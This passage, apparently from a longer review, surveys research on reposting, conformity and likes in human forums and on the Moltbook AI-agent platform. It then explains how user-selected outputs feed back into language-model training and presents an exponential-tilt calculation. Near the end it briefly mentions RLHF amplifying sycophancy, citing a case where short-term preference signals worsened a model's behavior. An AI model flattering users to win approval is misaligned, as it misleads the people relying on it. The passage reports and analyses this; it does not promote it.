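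A later experiment removed reposts themselves, which Facebook calls reshares. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting American users to feeds without reshares for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news by the end. Their political attitudes and polarization did not change detectably.

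Guess summed up this research in a Princeton SPIA (2023) news item, saying that features that help content spread "substantially shape people's experience" on a platform, but that evidence of effects on attitudes was limited. The loss of news knowledge fits the exposure explanation, since people can't learn from posts they don't see. But the experiment's main outcomes were knowledge and attitudes, not how people write. It also removed other people's reshares from view without stopping participants from resharing posts themselves, so it can't show what the act of reposting does.

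### Sharing, reading and producing

Laboratory studies come closer to testing the effect of reposting itself. Jiang, Hou and Wang (2016) built a site resembling Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, and tested students at Peking University. According to Pacific Standard's *The Trouble With Retweeting*, 80 students in one of the two experiments read 50 short messages. After each message, half the students could repost it or go on to the next one, and the other half could only go on.

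The option to repost made students understand the messages less well. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it encourages quick responses and leaves less time to think about what a message means. Jarrett reports for the British Psychological Society that students were also less likely to have properly understood the messages they chose to repost. This second result is weaker evidence because students may have picked messages that were provocative or hard to follow.

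*The Impact of Weibo Features on User's Information Comprehension* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment that varied the feedback function and the amount of interfering information. Each lowered comprehension, which the researchers attributed to greater cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands.

Ward, Zheng and Broniarczyk (2022), in *I share, therefore I know?*, found that sharing an article online made people feel more knowledgeable about its subject, even when they hadn't read it. They argue that people who share publicly present themselves as knowledgeable and then come to believe it. By the same logic, someone who reposts science may start to see themselves as a science person and write like one. This is the best available argument that reposting itself changes how people write, but Ward and colleagues measured how much people thought they knew, so extending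 their finding to writing style is speculative.

Producing words improves memory for them, but reposting doesn't involve generating words or reading them aloud. In the generation effect, which Slamecka and Graf described in 1978, people who complete a word from a clue (*rapid – f\_\_\_*) remember it better than people who read the finished pair (*rapid – fast*). Reading a word aloud also tends to make it easier to remember than reading it silently.

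People tend to reuse the kind of sentence they have just heard or read, an effect called structural priming. After a passive sentence about one subject, for example, speakers are more likely to describe an unrelated picture with another passive sentence. Bock, Dell, Chang and Onishi (2007) found that the effect was about as strong when speakers had only heard the first sentence as when they had said it themselves. Reading a feed could therefore influence a person's sentences whether or not they repost anything. But priming experiments usually last less than an hour, so they don't show that small effects add up over months.

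This evidence goes against the idea that people learn more from reposting text than from writing it, and it gives reposting no advantage over attentive reading either. Producing language helps people remember it, hearing or reading it is enough for some of its structure to carry over, and the option to repost makes people take in less of what they read. Understanding a text is different from picking up its style, so a distracted reader might still absorb a feed's tone, but there is no sign that reposting would help.

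The laboratory results are compatible with the Bluesky finding that people who wrote more posts of their own moved away from the News feed's style. Someone who writes chatty posts every day mostly practises being chatty, so how often people write matters less than whether they write in the feed's style. If influence is involved at all, heavier exposure to the feed remains the simplest explanation for the link between reposting and convergence.

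### How newcomers to human forums change

Long-running forums provide another kind of evidence because researchers can follow the same members for years. *Language use as a reflection of socialization in online communities* (Nguyen and Rosé, 2011) examines a forum for people with breast cancer. One member wrote "my husband" in an early post and, years later, used the forum's abbreviation *DH*, for "dear husband". Established members also wrote more informally and often addressed each other by name.

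To keep short-term visitors from distorting the results, the researchers included only the 3,012 members who stayed for at least two years. They aligned these members' posts by weeks since registration and compared the frequencies of 1,540 common words in each week of the first year with those in the whole second year. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also used in the KL penalty. Their fitted line starts at 0.121 and falls by about 0.001 a week, so the difference roughly halves over the year. The pattern stabilised after eight or nine months.

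The departure of members who wrote differently can't explain this well, because everyone in the sample stayed. But the study compares members' first year with their own second year, and any slow change would make later weeks look more like the second year. For example, someone who joins just after a diagnosis has different things to write about once treatment is over, and the word counts include words that depend on the subject. The shift toward the forum's abbreviations is harder to account for without learning, since the forum had to explain them to new users.

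*No Country for Old Members* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues, 2013) found a similar early phase of adaptation in beer-review forums. A post on Kilgarriff's blog, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, adds that members typically stopped adapting about a third of the way through their time there, whether they stayed one year or ten. After that, they kept the terms of their own generation while newer members adopted others. People who will stay for a long time may be more willing to adapt from the start, so how much a person learns may depend on traits they had when they joined.

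Berdicevskis and Erbro (2023), in *You say tomato, I say the same*, tested whether contact between particular people affects how similarly they write. On the Swedish forum Flashback, they compared pairs of users who had never interacted with pairs who had interacted at least ten times within a year in each of two subforums. They took one user's text from, say, the drugs section and the other's from the home section, so that a shared subject couldn't make the two look alike. They also controlled for text length by using samples of 3,000 words and punctuation marks in total.

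In seven of nine combinations of subforums, users became more alike whether or not they interacted. In four of these, interacting pairs clearly converged more than the others. In the home and drugs combination, the average distance fell by 0.101 for interacting pairs and by 0.028 for the others, which is large given that two Flashback users are typically about 0.13 apart within a single subforum. In the sport and culture combination, though, interacting pairs moved slightly apart on average while the others moved closer.

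Berdicevskis and Erbro argue that people becoming *more* similar over time can hardly be explained just by similar people tending to interact. That holds if people interact because they already write alike. But they may also share something that affects how their writing develops, like the doctoral students in the earlier example. Two users who have both started a new job might seek each other out and then change in the same direction. Even so, the fixed amount of text and the separation of subjects make this result stronger evidence of individual change than the correlation on the Italian Facebook pages.

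### The Moltbook case

Moltbook is a social platform for AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act on their own. Agents post and comment in forums organised by topic and vote on each other's posts, while people can only watch. Each agent has a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that can specify its personality and interests. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed the platform's first 100 days, from January to May 2026, when about 179,000 agents wrote 3.1 million posts.

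The researchers selected 42 forums with enough activity, leaving out a catch-all forum called *general*. They used embeddings to calculate the average similarity between posts in each forum each week. Similarity rose significantly in 12 forums, including several specialised ones, and fell significantly in 8, including large ones such as *introductions*. On average, similarity within a forum rose by 0.004 a week, while it fell by 0.003 a week in samples drawn from all 42 forums together. About a quarter of the average rise came from one forum, *usdc*, where similarity rose by 0.045 a week.

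Long-standing agents did not seem to be responsible for the convergence. Among agents active in at least 10 of the 18 calendar weeks, most forums showed no convergence or slight divergence, and none of the 12 converging forums showed significant convergence. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to their own forum's centroid (0.47 on average) than to that of a randomly chosen other forum (0.34).

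Li, Han and colleagues also found that agents whose posts were closer to the centre stayed longer, an average of 3.69 weeks against 3.40. They conclude that forums grew distinct by attracting and keeping agents that already fitted in. In this account, a group can converge and reward conformity without any member learning anything.

The evidence for retention is real but modest, since 0.29 weeks is about two days. Agents near the centre also posted more often, 8.1 times a week against 6.8, but this may be partly circular because the researchers measured each post's closeness to a centre that excluded that post but included the same agent's other posts. In a forum with the minimum of 500 posts, or about 28 a week, an agent that posts eight times a week helps determine the centre. In larger forums this hardly matters.

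The argument from first posts has a more serious weakness. An agent writes with the current thread in its context, and language models readily match the text in their context, as Blevins and colleagues found in dialogues. An agent could therefore adapt to a cybersecurity forum before its first post and would be counted as already similar when it arrived. Even if it doesn't match the forum's style, its first post is probably about cybersecurity, and the embedding measure includes subject matter. People may also adapt before their first post. Nguyen and Rosé note that newcomers to online communities often start by reading without posting.

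Li, Han and colleagues tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that agents' public profiles determine where they post. Profiles accounted for only 5.6 percent of the variation in similarity on arrival, and even agents with generic profiles such as "An autonomous agent" were closer to their chosen forum than to others. The researchers take this as support for attraction. But an agent that fits in at once despite an uninformative profile may just as well have adapted to what it read. Its system prompt, which the dataset doesn't include, might also have directed it to that forum.

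Comparing an agent's first post in a forum with its earlier posts elsewhere would help show whether reposting changes how agents write or marks those who are already alike. This comparison is possible for few agents, because most keep to one forum. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that 85.6 percent of agents kept to one forum in the first month.

Forums with a larger share of newcomers converged less, which is also hard to reconcile with attraction as the main cause. If well-matched newcomers made forums more uniform, we would expect forums with more newcomers to converge more. The researchers suggest that a stable core of members helps a forum develop its own language, but they had found no convergence among long-standing members.

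Posts closer to the forum's centroid tended to score higher. In a regression covering 348,212 posts, Li, Han and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.28 linking a post's similarity to the centroid with the logarithm of one plus its score. That coefficient is for a full unit of similarity, far more than posts normally differ. If a post were 0.1 more similar to the centroid, one plus its score would be about 2.8 percent higher, so a score of 9 would become about 9.3. The coefficient dropped to almost zero when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so the link is not a coincidence, but it could mean only that agents upvote posts that are on topic.

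If votes reward the centre, we might expect agents to move toward it. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents learn from votes in this way. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and picked the three with the highest and the three with the lowest vote scores in each. For example, an agent whose next ten posts were 0.02 closer to the popular posts and 0.01 further from the unpopular ones would score 0.03. The agents' scores centred on zero and looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes. This held whether they compared posts by meaning or by short sequences of words, a rough measure of style.

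The same researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on. None of these studies reports whether agents that *upvote* a forum's posts later write more like those posts, which would be the closest counterpart to the Bluesky finding.

The test of whether agents learn from votes may have been weak, because the median post in the longer dataset that Li, Han and colleagues used had a score of zero. An agent's three best and three worst posts may often have received the same feedback. An upvote on Moltbook also doesn't change the weights of the model behind the agent, so it can affect later posts only if the agent sees it and retains the information. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, but Li, Han and colleagues found no sign of explicit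 memory of past events. The agents may therefore have failed to learn from votes because of how they were built.

Feng and colleagues did find signs that agents respond to approval. The most popular agents in particular wrote more posts after their highest-scoring post than before it, and their later posts matched their stated personas less well. But posting more is not a change of style, and agents also drifted from their personas over time. Among those active for at least seven days, average similarity between persona and output fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Without a comparison group of agents that received no such votes, the drift can't be attributed to approval.

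*MoltNet* also reports that 57.2 percent of posts in the first month were nearly identical commands for creating and trading digital tokens, which is a reason for caution about all research on Moltbook's language. These commands made up 96 percent of posts on 9 February. Li, Han and colleagues don't describe removing them, but they required forums to have at least one comment for every two posts, which probably excluded forums that contained little else. The *usdc* forum shares its name with a digital currency, so templated posts might explain its unusually fast convergence.

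Members who stayed in the human forums changed how they wrote over months. Moltbook's long-standing agents apparently didn't, but the Moltbook data cover only 100 days. According to the fitted line for the breast cancer forum, members moved only about an eighth of the way toward their second-year language in the first 14 weeks. A change that small would be easy to miss on Moltbook, especially because each forum has few long-standing agents.

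The agents that fitted in best on Moltbook stayed longest, but *All Who Wander* found the opposite pattern among people.

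## How majorities and approval change what people produce

On Moltbook, posts that resembled the rest of their forum tended to score higher. Groups often approve of what their members already do, so it is hard to tell whether a member is following the group's behavior or its approval. Experiments can separate the two, for instance by surrounding someone with people who all give the same wrong answer, or by giving likes for something the rest of the group doesn't do.

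### Disagreeing with everyone in the room

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the people in the room were working with Asch, and in some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant answered near the end, after hearing most of the others. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants gave a wrong answer in 36.8 percent of the trials in which the group was wrong.

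That figure is a share of answers, and the share of people who gave in at least once is higher. Franzen and Mader give an error rate of 35 percent for a Bosnian replication, and *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that 59 percent of the replication's participants conformed at least once. Bond and Smith found an average error rate of 25 percent across 44 close replications.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern in 2021, with five confederates for each participant. They analysed the answers of 202 people, who each judged ten sets of lines. The confederates gave wrong answers on six of the ten. On those six, unpaid participants made errors 33 percent of the time, from 10 percent on one set to 47 percent on another. Participants who received one Swiss franc for every correct answer made errors 25 percent of the time. When the group was right,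 almost nobody made a mistake. Nobody judged the lines alone, and some were hard to tell apart, so a few of the errors may have been honest mistakes.

The same participants then answered five questions about Swiss politics after hearing the confederates agree on either yes or no. The table gives the percentage of participants who said yes.

| Question | Group said yes | Group said no |
|---|---|---|
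| More power for the federal government? | 27 | 3 |
| More power for trade unions? | 72 | 29 |
| More power for the employers' association? | 44 | 6 |
| More liberties for citizens? | 81 | 33 |
| More freedom for companies? | 46 | 8 |

The average gap is 38 percentage points. Suppose 40 percent of people would say yes to a question if asked alone, and 38 percent of those who disagree with the group give in. In a group that says yes, 40 + 0.38 × 60, or about 63 percent, will say yes. In a group that says no, 62 percent of the original 40, or about 25 percent, will still say yes. The gap between 63 and 25 equals the share of those who disagree and give in, so it can fairly be compared with the 33 percent on the line task. But many students may have given these general questions little thought, and firmer opinions might have shifted less.

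### Wanting to be right and wanting to be accepted

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. In informational influence, people want to be right and treat the others' answers as evidence. In normative influence, they want the others to accept them, or at least not think them odd.

One way to tell these apart is to let some participants answer in private. Those who only want to fit in should then go back to their own judgment, while those the group has convinced should not. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out a weakness in the usual design, which compares one set of people answering publicly with another answering privately. The people answering privately may find it strange that everyone else is answering aloud.

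People who are paid for correct answers have more reason to ignore the group when the answer is obvious and to rely on it when it isn't. Baron and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a study of 90 people, described by Franzen and Mader. The chance of a $20 prize cut conformity by about half on an easy task, to 15 percent, but raised it on a hard one. In online experiments by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people saw the most popular answer to each trivia question, and payment again made them agree with the majority more often. Some of these studies were small, but they suggest that informational influence matters more as people become less certain.

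The evidence for normative influence is not entirely clear. Franzen and Mader used a questionnaire to measure their participants' need for social approval. The scores did not predict conformity overall, and were weakly linked to it only among women.

A writing style is seldom right or wrong in the way that an answer about a line is, but a newcomer to a forum can be unsure what its members expect, and the members' posts are good evidence of what they expect. Both kinds of influence could therefore lead a newcomer to write as the members do.

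### Conformist transmission

The groups in Asch's experiments were unanimous, so someone who copied a randomly chosen confederate would have been wrong every time. An error rate of one third therefore can't show that people copy a majority more often than its share of the group would predict. Psychologists often use "conformity" in a broader sense, which *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* defines as any positive relationship between how common a behavior is and how likely a person is to perform it, so copying randomly chosen examples would count.

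Boyd and Richerson (1985) put the narrower sense of conformity into a formula, which Mesoudi derives step by step in the online tutorial *Model 5*. Suppose a share *p* of a forum's members write in lower case, and each newcomer looks at three members picked at random. If all three write the same way, so does the newcomer. If two of the three use lower case, a newcomer who copies one of them at random uses it with probability 2/3. A conformist uses it with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. If only one of the three uses lower case, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − *D*/3.

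The chance that all three use lower case is *p*³. It is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) for exactly two and 3*p*(1 − *p*)² for exactly one. The share of newcomers who will write in lower case is therefore

*p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)(2/3 + *D*/3) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²(1/3 − *D*/3)

which simplifies to

*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

If 60 percent of members use lower case and *D* is 0.5, the share among the next round of newcomers is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.624. If each round of newcomers replaces the one before, lower case reaches 77 percent after five rounds and 97 percent after ten.

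The factor 2*p* − 1 is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so only the majority form gains. If lower case had started at 40 percent, it would have dropped to 37.6 percent and eventually disappeared. The formula has no term for how much anyone likes lower case, so a form that most people find ugly would spread just as fast if it started in the majority.

When there are more than two forms, one can take over without starting with a majority. According to *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, if people look at three others and conform, the form that is most common at the start ends up as the only one. A greeting that 30 percent of a forum uses could take over as long as every other greeting is rarer.

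Conformity can have large effects even when it is too weak to notice in any one person. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a slightly different formula, in which the probability of adopting a form is *x*ᶠ / (*x*ᶠ + (1 − *x*)ᶠ), where *x* is its share and *f* the strength of conformity. At *f* = 1, people copy in proportion to what they see. At *f* = 1.1, a form with a share of 60 percent has a 61 percent chance of adoption, which is enough for the more common form to take over eventually. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need to observe about 20,000 choices to tell 61 percent from 60.

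Researchers disagree about how common conformist transmission is. Mesoudi cites several experiments in which people conformed in the strict sense. But *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* questions much of the evidence, because the S-shaped curve that researchers take as the mark of conformity can have other causes, such as people copying certain individuals more than others.

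Groups can also converge without disproportionately copying the majority. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* describes an experiment in an everyday setting where people saw others' cards, then wrote or drew on their own. They followed what they saw in proportion to its frequency or less, but they also slightly preferred writing. The researchers predict that a display of only drawings would therefore shift to about 80 percent writing as new cards replaced old ones. With conformity alone, it would have remained all drawings. Small preferences can thus matter more than majorities over time, provided people keep copying one another.

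### When popularity is visible

Platforms publicly display counts of other people's choices. In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied the effects of such counts. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

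The visible counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. Songs that people liked best without seeing counts rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one group that saw counts and 40th in another. Success was even more unequal and unpredictable when the site listed songs in order of popularity.

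Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a similar test with votes on text. Over five months, they gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site one fake upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers tended to correct them. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, mention a comparable experiment by Carman and colleagues on Reddit, where posts with artificially raised counts later got more upvotes and replies.

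A simple invented example shows how much early upvotes could matter. Two equally good posts start with one upvote each, and each new reader upvotes one of them with a probability equal to its share of the upvotes so far. After many readers, the first post's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so there is a one in five chance that one of the posts has at least 90 percent of the upvotes. If the first post had started with two upvotes, its expected final share would be two thirds. The fake votes on the news site had a much smaller effect because real readers also care what a post says.

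The number of likes a post gets depends partly on how many it already has. Someone who studies the most popular posts to learn what a community wants will also pick up features of posts that were merely lucky early on. Across many posts, this luck tends to average out, unless early votes systematically favour certain authors or styles.

### Posting more after getting likes

People and animals tend to repeat what brings a reward. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether this explains when people post. They adapted a theory of how quickly animals press a lever for food. In the simplest version, leaving a gap of *τ* days between posts carries a penalty of *C*/*τ* for the effort of posting and *R* × *τ* for the likes missed while waiting, where *C* reflects how much effort a post takes and *R* is the average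 number of likes per day. The total penalty is lowest at *τ* = √(*C*/*R*), so someone whose likes quadruple should post twice as often.

Lindström and colleagues fitted their model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. The model explained the timing of posts better than one without learning for about 70 percent of the Instagram users. The gap between their posts was about 18 percent, or eight hours, shorter when their estimated average reward was high than when it was low. To test whether likes caused the difference, the researchers had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and varied the number of likes they received. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts when likes were scarce.

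Likes only partly explain how often people post. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that the best model combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace. It also fitted better than the model by Lindström and colleagues. Habit counted for somewhat more among people who posted often, though the relationship was weak. The people who supply most of a feed's text may therefore respond less to likes than others do.

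Neither study examined what people wrote, but a change in how often people post can alter a community's language even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose 50 members of a forum write in lower case, 50 use capitals, and everyone posts ten times a week. Lower-case posts then start to attract more likes, and their authors shorten the gaps between posts by 18 percent. They now write about 12.2 posts a week each, which raises the lower-case share of the forum's posts from 50 to 55 percent.

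### Changing what they write

Likes can also affect the content of posts. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and applied it to the users' 12.7 million tweets.

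If a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. This estimate controls for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. Feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

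Users in both groups expressed more outrage the day after they received more likes than expected. After fewer likes than expected, only those who had tweeted about Kavanaugh expressed less outrage. Brady and colleagues suggest that people responded less consistently to a shortfall because missing likes are easy to overlook.

Lambert and colleagues tested whether Reddit users who had a successful post then wrote more like it. They compared users who had a post in the top quarter of scores for its subreddit (a forum on the site) with similar users whose post scored in the bottom half, and looked at both groups' posts over the following two weeks. The successful users' later posts scored 57 percent higher than expected. These users also posted 2 percent more often, and moderators removed slightly fewer of their posts. But their later texts were 0.34 percent further from the successful post than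 expected, which is practically no change.

Much of the rise in scores could reflect differences in skill rather than learning. Suppose half of all users are skilled, with a 40 percent chance that any post will be a hit, and the other half have a 10 percent chance. A researcher picks users whose previous post was not a hit, so that everyone has the same record. Those whose next post is a hit are mostly skilled, and 32 percent of them will have a hit with the post after that. Among those whose next post is not a hit, only 19 percent will. The first group does about two thirds better even though nobody has learned anything. Lambert and colleagues matched users on their average earlier score and other characteristics, and none of the users had a highly upvoted post in the preceding two weeks. A hit could therefore still be a sign of ability that the earlier scores didn't show.

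The finding on text has a different limitation. Lambert and colleagues compared embeddings of whole posts with the embedding of a single successful post, so a user who learned to write shorter sentences and then changed the subject would appear to have moved away from it. Many Reddit posts also contain little text. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) cites a study by Gurjar and colleagues in which people whose content suddenly went viral did the opposite, making their later posts more like the viral one. People may learn more from a burst of attention than from an ordinary good score. Newcomers to Reddit also stayed closer to their successful posts than established users did, which fits the weaker effect of feedback on experienced Twitter users.

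### What earns approval on Reddit

Goyal and colleagues examined which features of a post's language earn approval. Using 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, they compared posts by authors with similar records in the same community. The table shows some of their odds ratios. Each is the factor by which the odds of success are multiplied when a feature increases by one standard deviation. Users paid to give awards and gold as marks of approval. A dash means the study reported no significant effect.

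| Feature of the post | High score | Award | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | 1.43 | 1.15 | – |
| Is easy to read | 1.40 | – | – |
| Consists largely of questions | 0.71 | 0.81 | – |
| Has many conjunctions | 0.92 | 0.97 | – |
| Has many adverbs | 1.05 | 0.98 | – |
| Hedges (*maybe*, *perhaps*) | 0.97 | 0.98 | – |
| Mentions money | – | 1.03 | 1.04 |
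| Expresses sadness | 1.01 | – | 1.06 |

A post with a 25 percent chance of a high score has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.40 raises the chance to about 32 percent, and multiplying them by 0.71 lowers it to about 19 percent. Hedging would lower it only to about 24 percent. A few features change the chance noticeably, but most of the others have little effect individually.

The amplified style also depends on how people show approval. Adverbs slightly raised a post's score but lowered its chances of an award, and mentions of money helped only with the paid forms of approval. Someone who learned from upvotes would therefore pick up a somewhat different style than someone who learned from awards.

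Goyal and colleagues describe these effects as causal, on the assumption that nothing they left out affects both the language and the votes. Pictures could easily affect both. A cat photo may have a short title that is easy to read and has few conjunctions, but people may upvote it because of the cat. The researchers acknowledge that attached media may matter and that their method only partly accounts for it. The table is therefore better evidence of what popular posts look like than of what an author would gain by changing a sentence.

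### A group's norm and what pays

People learn a group's norm from approval when members like what they themselves usually do. Someone who follows either the approval or the majority will then end up writing like the group. When members like something that few of them do, people learn from approval only what the group rewards, not what its members usually do.

Brady and colleagues created both situations in the laboratory. In each of two experiments, 120 people scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. For some, 9 of the 12 tweets expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Everyone then chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet 30 times, trying to get as many likes as possible. On the first choice, before any feedback, people tended to pick the kind of tweet most common in their feed. This tendency was stronger in the outraged network, where the odds of choosing outrage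 were almost 5 to 1. But the outraged tweets in that feed also displayed more likes than the neutral ones, so people may have been following visible approval as well as the majority.

In the first experiment, choosing outrage earned more likes whichever feed people had seen. Those who had seen only neutral tweets started out neutral, but the likes taught them to choose outrage more and more often, even though the network appeared to favor neutral tweets. In the second experiment, likes went to whatever was common in the feed, so learning from approval reinforced the norm. In both experiments, feedback changed people's choices less if they had seen the outraged feed, perhaps because they already knew what would earn likes.

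These experiments show that people can learn from likes when they are trying to get them, but not how hard people try in ordinary life. Participants selected tweets that somebody else had written, which is closer to reposting than to writing.

The formula for conformity can be extended to show when a rewarded minority style will spread. Suppose approval adds a second term, *s* *p*(1 − *p*), where *s* measures how much more readily people take up the better-liked form. The total change per round is then

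*p*(1 − *p*) [*s* + *D*(2*p* − 1)]

A minority form grows only if *s* is greater than *D*(1 − 2*p*). With *D* at 0.5, a form that 40 percent of people use needs an *s* above 0.1, but one that 10 percent use needs an *s* above 0.4. Conformity therefore makes it harder for rare forms to replace established ones, even when people would like the rare forms better. This effect weakens as the rare form spreads. Once the better-liked form is in the majority, both terms increase its share.

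Reddit communities sometimes approve of things they have not written down as norms. Goyal and colleagues checked subreddits' published rules, which mostly concerned civility and formatting, and found none that advised people on the features of language that went with high scores. The small drop in removals after a successful post suggests that approval can also coincide with the rules. That drop was larger for newcomers, who have the most to learn.

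Approval may also keep groups different from one another. The model in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* predicts that groups keep separate traditions because members reinforce norms, and that conformity alone would not maintain them.

People can also be wrong about what their group does. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that readers overestimated how outraged people were when they wrote posts. This led readers to overestimate the outrage of the whole group and to believe that hostile communication was more normal than it was. A person who tries to fit in could then converge on a norm more hostile than the group's actual one.

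### Moving away from the majority

The parameter *D* in the conformist formula can also be negative, which means that people avoid what most others do. If *D* is −0.5, a form with a 60 percent share drops to 57.6 percent and keeps drifting toward 50 percent. A population in which everyone avoids the majority therefore ends up evenly mixed.

People often avoid one particular group's style rather than whatever is most common. The Welsh learners whose accents broadened when an English-sounding speaker insulted their language were moving away from him and toward other Welsh speakers. Berger and Heath (2008) observed something similar with charity wristbands at Stanford University. Students in one dormitory stopped wearing them after members of a neighbouring dormitory with a reputation for being geeky started to. The wristbands now suggested membership of the wrong group, though they were no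 less attractive in themselves. A feature of style that once earned many likes can lose its appeal in the same way if too many of the wrong people adopt it.

Disapproval doesn't reliably make people conform either. Lindström and colleagues describe a study in which people whose posts received negative evaluations later wrote worse posts, although learning theory predicts that they would improve.

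## How amplified outputs enter training, and what the mathematics predicts

Likes can influence people as soon as people notice them, but they affect a language model's weights only if a developer uses them to select or score training text, or collects text that someone else has already filtered by likes.

### Three routes into training

Amplified outputs enter training most directly when a developer fine-tunes a model on outputs that users selected. The model generates several outputs for a prompt, a user picks one, and the developer adds it to a dataset. The developer doesn't need scores and can discard the rejected outputs.

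*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from image generation. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt and lets the user request one in higher resolution. The dataset JourneyDB collects the images that users chose this way, so anyone who trains a generator on JourneyDB trains it on users' picks.

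The second route is reinforcement learning with a reward model, which the developer trains to predict the reactions of users or paid raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI attributed a change for the worse in a model's behavior to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

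Amplified outputs can enter training by a third route even if developers don't plan to train on anyone's reactions. People post chatbot outputs online, others upvote some of them, and developers later collect text from the web and filter it for quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such filter, a classifier trained to distinguish good text from ordinary web text. The examples of good text included chatbot conversations and answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers followed an earlier recipe that, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), used the forum's top-scoring answers.

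The classifier scored 9.7 billion web documents. The developers sorted the documents within each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels, then used those levels to decide which documents to keep and which to repeat. An upvote on a clear Reddit explanation of thunder can therefore slightly influence which pages about tax law a model learns from.

Reposting has less influence on this route than upvoting. The Olmo developers removed exact copies, which cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, so a text copied a thousand times counted only once. They note that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but removing duplicates discards that information.

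### Picking one output, again and again

Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens if a developer repeatedly retrains a model only on the outputs that users pick. In each round, a user sees *K* independently generated outputs and picks one. Each output *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), which represents how much users like it. The user's chance of picking *x* is proportional to exp(*r*(*x*)), which means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *r*(*x*). If one of two outputs has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the user picks the first with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73 percent.

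Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model generates *x*. Since any of the *K* outputs could be *x*, its share of the picks is

*p*(*x*) × average of [ *K* exp(*r*(*x*)) / (exp(*r*(*x*)) + sum of exp(*r*) for the other *K* − 1 outputs) ]

where the average is over the other outputs the user might see. If *K* is large, the denominator is close to *K* times E[exp(*r*)], the average of exp(*r*) over everything the model generates. The two *K*s then cancel. If retraining makes the model match the picks exactly, its new probabilities are

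*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)) / E[exp(*r*)]

This change, called an exponential tilt, multiplies each output's probability by *e* raised to that output's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose a chatbot's replies start out 60 percent plain, 30 percent warm and 10 percent effusive, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the shares by 1, 1.65 and 2.72 gives 60, 49.5 and 27.2. Rescaling these to total 100 percent gives new shares of 44, 36 and 20 percent. The table shows what happens if this continues.

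| Round | Plain (%) | Warm (%) | Effusive (%) | Average reward | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.113 |
| 1 | 44 | 36 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 28 | 38 | 34 | 0.53 | 0.154 |
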